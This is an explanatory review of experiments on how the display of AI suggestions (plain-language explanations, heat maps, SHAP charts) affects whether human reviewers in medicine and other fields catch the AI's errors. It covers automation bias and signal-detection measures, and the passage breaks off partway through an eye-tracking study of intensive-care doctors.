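# How the presentation of AI suggestions affects whether human reviewers catch errors

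## How people review AI suggestions and how experiments score them

In many jobs, a person now reviews what an AI system proposes. A radiologist confirms or changes a suggested diagnosis, a translator edits a machine draft, and a programmer merges or refuses a code change. A suggestion is any AI output that a person has to accept, correct or reject. The person stays involved partly because AI systems make mistakes and partly because, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out, the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. These arrangements assume that reviewers catch errors, and researchers have run many experiments on whether the way the screen shows a suggestion changes how often they do.

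A reviewer can fail to stop an AI error at any of four steps, and a display that helps with one step may do nothing for the next. For example, a patient asks his doctor whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and a language model drafts a friendly reply approving it. His record lists a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky. The doctor first has to notice that something is wrong, which means remembering the record or opening it. She then has to locate the problem in the sentence about ibuprofen rather than the one about resting the knee, and decide that her doubt is strong enough to override the draft. Finally, she has to correct the error, and replacing ibuprofen with a closely related painkiller would leave the patient no safer.

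*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check clinical notes, cites a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. The experimenters planted the errors so that they knew what a reviewer should catch. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them, and did no better with false statements than with missing information.

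### Presentation and content

Presentation is the form in which a suggestion and its supporting information appear, as distinct from what the model concluded. Suppose an analyst asks how many customers left in March, and the model writes and runs a query in the database language SQL. The screen could show the query or a sentence such as "customers who cancelled between 1 and 31 March, leaving out free trials". The query is raw output, meaning what the model or its tools produce before anyone adapts it for readers. Raw output also includes formulas, scores and unedited reasoning traces (the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer). The sentence is a human-friendly form of the same output, as a diagram or a summary would be.

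In practice, changing the form of a suggestion can also change its content. If the sentence leaves out the words about free trials, the analyst can't catch a mistake in that part of the query, however carefully they read. A chart can leave out a column, and an explanation can add a reason that the answer alone didn't give. So when two displays produce different results, it matters whether both showed reviewers the same information or one showed more.

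### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea to aviation research and names one reader study as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias's size in medicine. In that study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, May 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which was presented as an AI system's output but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

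| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions right. The inexperienced readers were also much more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that put an image in too alarming a category.

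The radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore compares their performance with wrong advice to their performance with correct advice, and doesn't show how they would have done alone. Some of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped them.

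*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison with unaided readers, on a smaller scale. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when they could see the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the change among moderately experienced readers could easily be noise, but the drop among inexperienced readers is hard to dismiss, and the false marks made them worse than they were without AI.

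Reviewers can go wrong just as badly when the AI fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Trust in computers therefore looks like too narrow an explanation, since people who are unsure also take advice from other people.

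Several terms for how people respond to AI suggestions are easy to confuse. Compliance means following a suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. The wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. Over-reliance means doing worse with a wrong suggestion than one would have done without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion. These terms all describe behavior, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress is different from trust, an attitude. Someone may distrust a tool and still use its answer to save time.

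Published papers use the terms more loosely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half of them counted any wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided. This method also counts mistakes people make because the task is hard, so reviewers doing hard tasks will seem more gullible than they are.

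### The standard experiment

Most experiments on presentation follow the same basic design. Researchers collect cases with known answers and prepare a suggestion for each, planting errors in some. They randomly assign reviewers to displays that show the same suggestions in different forms. Another group works without suggestions. Researchers need this group to support a claim of over-reliance, because it shows how many of the same cases people get wrong by themselves.

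Reviewers may see the AI's suggestion from the start, or they may answer first and then revise after seeing it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the answer-first procedure at least in part. It lets researchers distinguish reviewers who changed their answer because of the AI from those who already agreed with it, but few workplaces follow this procedure. Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 studies, and the AI was simulated in 7, as it was in the mammography study.

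Experiments usually measure time, accuracy and compliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) illustrates why one measure is not enough. Its 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation, prepared with GPT-4 and right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. A last group got only the tools. People with just the recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and those with just the tools averaged 48.5. Judged by time alone, the bare recommendation was clearly best. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different mixes of errors.

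Time is the easiest outcome to misread, because reviewers can finish faster by skipping the checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) describes two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief containing two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo recommends reporting the minutes saved alongside the extra errors let through, and stating how long each error would have to take to deal with later to cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The same calculation can compare two ways of displaying one tool's suggestions.

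### From acceptance rates to accuracy

How accurate the final decisions are depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *a* the share of right suggestions that reviewers accept, *w* the wrong acceptance rate, and *r* the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong suggestion replaces it with a right answer. Then

final accuracy = (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·(1 − *w*)·*r*

The first term covers right suggestions that reviewers accept, and the second covers wrong ones that they reject and repair. The formula treats every rejected right suggestion as a wrong final answer. This is exact for yes-or-no questions, but it underestimates the accuracy of a translator, who may reject a good sentence and write another good one.

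An invented example shows how the terms trade off. With Display A, which is spare and technical, reviewers accept 90% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. With Display B, which presents the same suggestions in smoother prose, they accept 97.5% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Reviewers properly correct every error they reject, so *r* = 1.

| | Display A (*a* = 0.90, *w* = 0.60) | Display B (*a* = 0.975, *w* = 0.80) |
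|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy at *e* = 0.2 | 80% | 82% |
| Errors accepted per 100 suggestions at *e* = 0.2 | 12 | 16 |
| Final accuracy at *e* = 0.5 | 65% | about 59% |
| Errors accepted per 100 suggestions at *e* = 0.5 | 30 | 40 |

When 20 of every hundred suggestions are wrong, reviewers using display B miss four more errors than those using display A, but they reject only two right suggestions instead of eight, so they are more accurate overall. When 50 of every hundred are wrong, B's extra missed errors outnumber the right suggestions it saves, and A's reviewers are more accurate. The two displays tie at an error rate of about 27%. A paper that tested them at 20% and a paper that tested them at 50% would therefore recommend opposite designs, even though both calculated accuracy correctly.

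The formula also gives the accuracy that would result if nobody reviewed anything, a comparison that experiments sometimes leave out. At *e* = 0.2, accepting every suggestion yields 80% accuracy, the same as A's reviewers achieve, because in every 100 suggestions they correct eight errors and reject eight right answers. At *e* = 0.02, accepting every suggestion yields 98%, against 89% for A and 96% for B. Review can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, since a needless rejection may waste a minute while an accepted drug error may put someone in hospital. This difference is a reason to report the two kinds of mistake separately and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

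Accuracy also depends on how often reviewers fix the errors they catch. If they fix only half (*r* = 0.5), A's accuracy at *e* = 0.2 drops to 76% and B's to 80%. The error rate at which A and B tie rises to about 43%, because catching an error is worth less when the reviewer can't fix it. An experiment that asks only for "accept" or "reject" doesn't measure *r*, but the doctor with the ibuprofen message needs to both catch errors and fix them.

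How often people follow an AI overall shows very little about whether they catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they reject only its wrong suggestions and answer those cases correctly, but 33.3% if they reject only correct suggestions.

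### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a statistical method from research on perception, separates two reasons why a reviewer might accept many wrong suggestions. One is poor discrimination: the reviewer cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The other is a general readiness to accept. Berger and colleagues apply the theory to advice by treating the acceptance of a right suggestion as a hit and the acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm. With *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.975) = 1.96, the two measures are

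*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ · [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*w*)]

A *d′* of zero means reviewers accept right and wrong suggestions equally often, and higher values mean they tell the two apart better. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting suggestions, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them.

| | *z*(*a*) | *z*(*w*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
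| Display B | 1.96 | 0.84 | 1.12 | −1.40 |

Someone who looked only at the wrong acceptance rates, 60% and 80%, would conclude that display B dulls people's judgement. Yet its reviewers discriminate slightly better than A's. They are just far readier to say yes. If they kept their discrimination and went back to A's level of readiness, they would accept about 91% of right suggestions and 58% of wrong ones, which beats A on both counts. That suggests a different repair: leave the prose alone and do something about the reviewers' caution. (The calculation assumes that right and wrong suggestions vary equally in how convincing they look. If they do not, a difference as small as 1.03 against 1.12 could be an artefact.)

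In Berger and colleagues' model, accepting AI suggestions more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when the person is more accurate. Being better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones helps in both cases.

Benk and Miller found a display effect of the second type in their word puzzles. Their *c* measures readiness to declare that a theme is present, which is not quite the same as readiness to accept the AI's advice. All three displays with a recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, while the tools without a recommendation did not change it significantly. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the displays. So people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, and the accuracy figures did not show this. The displays varied somewhat in content as well as form, since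 an explanation adds information and the last display removed the recommendation.

Values of *c* from different study designs are hard to compare. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted correct advice that conflicted with their first answer only 34% of the time, and kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. They suggest that people tend to resist advice, whereas the mammography study suggests that people are easily swayed by it. Much of the difference probably comes from which cases are counted, since the pooled figures include only cases where the advice conflicted with an answer the person had already formed.

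### Noticing an error without acting on it

A reviewer can also complete one step of review without completing another. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. They discarded the false scores that could not be checked against the video itself, which left 26. In the instructions, they warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention that anyone had altered its scores.

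The raters agreed less with planted errors than with correct AI scores, with average agreement of 2.73 and 3.85 out of 5, respectively. A randomly chosen planted error had lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If an agreement of 2 or less counts as a catch, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Treated as acceptance rates (*a* = 0.90, *w* = 0.56), these results give a *d′* of about 1.13 and a *c* of about −0.72, close to the values for the invented display A.

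The raters' own scores barely reflected any of this. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues read this as recognition without revision. That reading is fair, but leaving a score unchanged isn't necessarily a mistake, since a rater who already has a sound score should keep it when shown a bad one. When raters did revise a score next to a planted error, they moved it towards the false score 17% of the time.

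The study shows how much the choice of outcome matters. An experimenter who recorded only revisions would have concluded that the raters could barely tell good advice from bad, but the agreement ratings show that they could. The layout matters too, because experts who did nothing kept their own scores. If the form had been pre-filled with the AI's score, a rater who had doubts but did nothing would have left any error in place. The size of any benefit from the tool remains uncertain because the sample is small, one researcher settled the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, and no group re-scored the videos without AI.

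### When errors are rare

Experimenters use a much higher share of wrong suggestions than a working tool would produce. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images in the mammography study and 30% of the word puzzles. Experimenters often raise the share of positive cases too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, while the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found five or six cancers per thousand women. Experimenters add errors so that they have enough to measure. If 2% of suggestions were wrong, a participant who reviewed a hundred would see about two errors, which is too few to estimate how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions.

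People may stop looking for things they seldom find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs even without AI. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made this worse, because most of them were biased in the same direction.

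*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether the same holds for rare mistakes by an AI. Online participants searched cluttered images for a perfect T among lopsided ones, while a simulated AI drew boxes around supposed Ts. The AI was right on between 50% and 95% of images, depending on which of six groups the participant was in (208 people in all). Participants were more accurate overall when the boxes were more accurate, but they were worse at catching the AI's false alarms. People with the 50% system caught almost all of these, which required looking only at the single letter inside the box. People with the 95% system caught a significantly smaller share.

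Missed targets were a bigger problem at every error rate. When the simulated AI left a T unmarked or boxed the wrong letter, participants answered correctly less than 70% of the time. When the AI missed a target, they found that target less often than people who worked with no boxes, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Beliefs about the system seemed to matter too. Among those who used the 50% system, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images the AI got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy about right. That comparison was exploratory and involved few people.

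The evidence is limited, because each participant in the group with 95% accuracy saw only two errors of each type. Matzen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 587 people at accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. Participants were somewhat worse at catching false alarms and missed targets when the system was more accurate, but the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant. Even the most accurate of these systems was wrong on one image in 20, far more often than one in a thousand.

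Lijo's theoretical model is consistent with this. In it, a worker weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of missing an error. As the error rate the worker believes in falls, the optimal amount of checking falls with its logarithm, and is zero below a threshold. If an error takes a mean of five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, but costs 600 minutes if missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. Some loss of vigilance is therefore rational, and the harm comes from overestimating the tool. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the results are not evidence about people.

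People may rely on a tool less than its record justifies. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarising earlier research on diagnostic automation, notes that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but fall increasingly short of the dependence its reliability warrants. A reviewer can overrule a very good system too often and still accept the few mistakes it makes.

Planted errors may make reviewers more alert. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites earlier findings that people who met system errors during training checked more afterwards. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% and varied only the share among the images that gave labellers feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses. If frequent, findable errors have the same effect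 on people who review AI suggestions, laboratory studies overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

At *e* = 0.02, the accuracy formula favours display B over display A by seven percentage points. This calculation uses laboratory values of *a* and *w*, so it holds only if both rates stay the same as errors become rarer. The letter-search results suggest that *w* rises. If it rises by different amounts under different displays, the order of A and B on errors caught could also change. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the display and the error rate, and gives each reviewer enough suggestions to measure how often they catch rare errors.

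## Plain-language explanations compared with heat maps, charts and numbers

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. For a chest X-ray, it computes a score for each finding it can detect, such as pneumonia. Its developers set a threshold for each score, and the software displays "pneumonia" when the pneumonia score is above its threshold. This label alone is the least a reviewer can receive. It doesn't show how far the score was above the threshold, as a confidence score would, or which parts of the image affected the score.

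For images, developers often add a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the model. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the grid of visual features that the network computes from the image. It measures how strongly the pneumonia score responds to each kind of feature, weights the features by that response, and adds them up in each cell. Cells with high totals appear hot. The network trained for *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) has a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the X-ray. Such a map can direct a doctor to the lower left lung, but it can't outline a small shadow or show what the model detected in the hot region.

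For tables of data, the usual addition is a feature attribution, a set of numbers stating how much each input contributed to the prediction. The common method, SHAP, splits a prediction *f*(*x*) into a base value and one contribution for each input:

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + …

An input's effect can depend on which other inputs the model already has, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 30%. For one applicant, the estimate is 50% given only that his account is overdrawn, 40% given only that he is unemployed, and 70% given both. The overdrawn account adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 25. Unemployment adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The average risk plus the two SHAP values equals the applicant's estimated risk (30 + 25 +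 15 = 70).

A SHAP chart shows these values as bars. It can explain the whole prediction, but only to a reader who knows what the bars mean. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised the bars for giving a quick overview, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience, but one clinician admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

### What changes when numbers become sentences

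Developers turn such output into prose in two main ways. One is to pass the numbers to a language model. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, one person's details and the SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important inputs and ended with a summary. They call the results SHAPstories.

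A story of this kind leaves out the smaller contributions and most of the information about size, and it also adds details. One SHAPstory about a student who the model predicted would fail mathematics suggested that poor health might be affecting the student's ability to focus. The story added that explanation, since the SHAP values record only how far the health entry moved the model's prediction. Another story described a rejected loan applicant as living in his own house, although the data listed him as renting. A reviewer would need the data table to catch that error. Five of the data scientists who took part in the research complained that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

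The other way is to train a model on explanations people wrote. Kayser and colleagues used sentences from routine radiology reports in which radiologists had linked a finding to the evidence for it. Their system picks a finding, then generates a sentence to go with it. If it wrongly picks pneumonia, it still writes the kind of sentence radiologists write when they see pneumonia. Unlike a language model's reasoning trace, both kinds of text come after the prediction and play no part in producing it.

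### The chest X-ray experiment

Kayser and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of prose with heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the suggested finding alone, the finding with a saliency map, the finding with a prose explanation, and the finding with both. For every X-ray, participants said whether the suggested finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time in every display. The same classifier produced all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI model. They also promised double pay to the top 20% of participants.

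Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw only prose were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw prose and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. Because the advice was right in 70% of cases, a gain of about 3 points on those cases would be enough to offset a 7.3-point loss on the rest. Participants also agreed with the AI more often when they saw only prose, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

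The participants' preferences ran almost the other way.

| Display | Time per X-ray | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Share ranking it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding alone | 36.0 seconds | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Finding and map | 39.6 seconds | 3.11 | 6.7% |
| Finding and prose | 42.8 seconds | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Finding, map and prose | 43.1 seconds | 2.05 | 40.0% |

Participants believed that the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the model with prose, though the two were equally accurate. They also rated prose highest on all five qualities in the survey. Reading the prose took time, but adding a map to it added only 0.3 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

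Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each suggested finding was really there and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four combinations of explanation quality and right or wrong advice.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
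| Wrong advice | "Revealing": the AI suggested collapsed lung tissue, and the poor explanations helped participants see the error | "Misleading": the AI suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanations led participants to agree |
| Right advice | "Confusing": the AI correctly suggested inhaled material, but accuracy was lower than with no explanation | "Convincing": the AI correctly suggested pneumonia, and accuracy was high, especially with prose |

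When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy was highest with both map and prose. It was 6.3 points higher than with the finding alone, 7.1 higher than with prose alone and 4.5 higher than with the map alone. When they didn't match, explanations tended to reduce accuracy, which fell by 4.9 points with the map alone.

The quality of the explanation mattered less when it was prose alone. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with good prose than with no explanation. They were also more forgiving of poor prose than of poor maps. When the advice was right, those who saw poor prose were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw a poor map. This pattern seems to reflect a greater readiness to accept advice more than a change in how well participants judged individual cases.

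These results have two limitations. Kayser and colleagues chose cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, so mismatches between advice and explanation may be more common in the study than in a working system. They also made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The advantage of combining map and prose in the matching cases remained significant.

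### Why a good explanation of wrong advice misleads

An explanation can be accurate even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. For example, an AI might suggest pneumonia from an X-ray and explain that the hazy patches at the base of both lungs are consistent with it. A doctor can find the patches and confirm that pneumonia can look like this. But collapsed lung tissue can look the same, and in this patient it is the cause. Reading the explanation more carefully would not help the doctor catch the error, because it gives no reason to prefer pneumonia to collapsed tissue.

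A good explanation is evidence for the advice only if right advice gets good explanations more often than wrong advice does. Seeing one multiplies the odds that the advice is right by the ratio of those two rates. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives good explanations for 70% of its right suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones. A good explanation then raises the chance that the advice is right from 70% to about 84%. If a fluent text generator writes something convincing every time, both rates are near 100% and the chance stays at 70%, though the reader may well feel surer.

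Errors in heat maps can be easier to see than errors in prose, for instance when a map highlights a shoulder but the suggestion concerns a lung. In Kayser and colleagues' study, when participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated saliency maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. There was no such pattern for prose, with or without a map.

Reviewers may not act on an explanation even when it shows that the AI is relying on the wrong features. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations, as The Hospitalist reported. The clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard AI and its explanations,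 but fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not restore accuracy, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician has to realise that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then treat this as a reason to doubt the prediction.

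### Heat maps with and without a verdict

Every map in the chest X-ray experiment came with a suggested finding, whereas Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested what a map does before the reader knows the AI's verdict. They gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, three examinations each of arms, hands or fingers, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants judged each image unaided, then with a heat map, and then received the AI's yes-or-no verdict on the whole examination, with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

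| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After the heat map | After the yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On average, the heat map barely changed participants' accuracy, but it made them significantly less accurate on examinations that contained an abnormality. The verdict improved accuracy significantly when it was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Students changed their minds after 23.5% of heat maps and 32.7% of verdicts, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified staff.

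The comparison somewhat favours the verdict, because participants always saw it last, after viewing every image in the examination, whereas they judged the heat maps one image at a time. Seeing all the images may explain some of the rise from 52.8% to 60.6%. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants working on a mobile phone. Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, which was sensible given that the AI was right 57% of the time.

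Doctors often object to the heat maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a paper on a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained of highlights that were too broad or in the wrong place. Five distrusted the model fully and the other two leaned towards distrust. Four trainee doctors who tried an eye-disease tool in *Co-Annotator* (2026) wanted its heat maps cut down to two or three points, each with a reason. These small studies recorded opinions, which may not show how useful the maps are. In the chest X-ray results, the heat map was the least popular display, but people who saw it caught more errors than people who read prose.

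### Charts and stories

Prose does much better against SHAP charts when the measure is how well people understand the model. Martens and colleagues asked 68 lay people to play a bank employee evaluating an AI's decisions about loan applicants. Each person answered four types of question twice, once with a prose explanation called a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP chart, always about a different applicant.

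| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the top two questions are statistically significant. The largest difference probably overstates the stories' advantage, because GPT-4 was told to end each story with a summary and the question asks readers to pick a summary. The question about changing inputs is a better test of understanding, and stories did better on it too, by 16 points.

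Respondents took about a minute per question, and 10.6% longer with stories, but 72.1% of them favoured the stories for speed. In a separate survey, 66 lay people rated the story a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction in 93.2% of judgements, and agreed in 79.7% of responses that the stories made people more confident in their understanding. Most of the data scientists expected the stories to help lay readers, but only 38.9% felt more confident themselves when given the stories. Martens and colleagues did not measure trust in the model separately from these ratings.

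These results don't show whether stories help people catch errors. On the lending question, participants could agree or disagree with the model's answer, but there was no right answer to compare it with. Stories and charts tied exactly on this question. A person can understand why a model rejected an applicant without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

Narrative explanations seem to appeal to people partly because they are text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two methods of explanation with members of the public and medical students. One method got higher ratings for comprehension and trust, but when the researchers took format into account, most of its advantage came from a preference for text over charts. Chat makes text more appealing still. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared chat assistants with a dashboard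 in a loan-approval task. According to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), which criticises this line of work, the version built on a language model raised engagement and perceived trust among the 306 participants. Its main criticism is that such studies rarely test whether narratives help people detect errors better than seeing the AI's output alone.

### Good prose about bad data

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took up that complaint in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models in place of people. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn its SHAP values into prose. The same two models acted as judges in five tasks, with and without the prose. The judges saw the input data in every condition, and nearly always the SHAP values too, so the prose mostly repeated what they already had. The study collected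 2,730 judgements on 60 weeks of data.

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with prose about another week as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with the wrong week's prose) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
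| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The two bottom rows belong to one task, and the last row is the only one where prose significantly changed accuracy. To produce the unreliable forecasts, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of past electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. Without any check on whether the data made sense, the model made a bad forecast from it, the SHAP values described that forecast faithfully, and the prose made it sound reasonable.

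Analyzing these results with signal detection theory leads to a slightly different interpretation from the paper's. The judges accepted 95% of reliable forecasts and 70% of unreliable ones without prose, and 98.3% and 85% with it. Discrimination (*d′*) is about 1.1 in both conditions, while response bias (*c*) moves from −1.08 to −1.58. On these figures, prose made the judges much more willing to call any forecast reliable, with little change in their ability to tell good forecasts from bad.

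Lukassen and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that the mere presence of text raises confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right prose and 3.90 with prose about the wrong week. Only the increase with the right prose was clearly significant, and in the first task, adding prose to the same data did not significantly raise confidence. The study measures trust only through the judges' stated confidence and has no decision times. Its results suggest what to test in people but don't show how people behave.

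### Where reviewers look

If explanations help people reject bad advice, people should consult them when the advice looks bad. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether 19 intensive-care doctors did this. Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. The doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then displayed an AI recommendation, and the doctors could revise their doses. For two patients, the recommendation was a dangerous overdose or underdose.

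The screen showed four explanations at once around the recommendation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had influenced the AI most.

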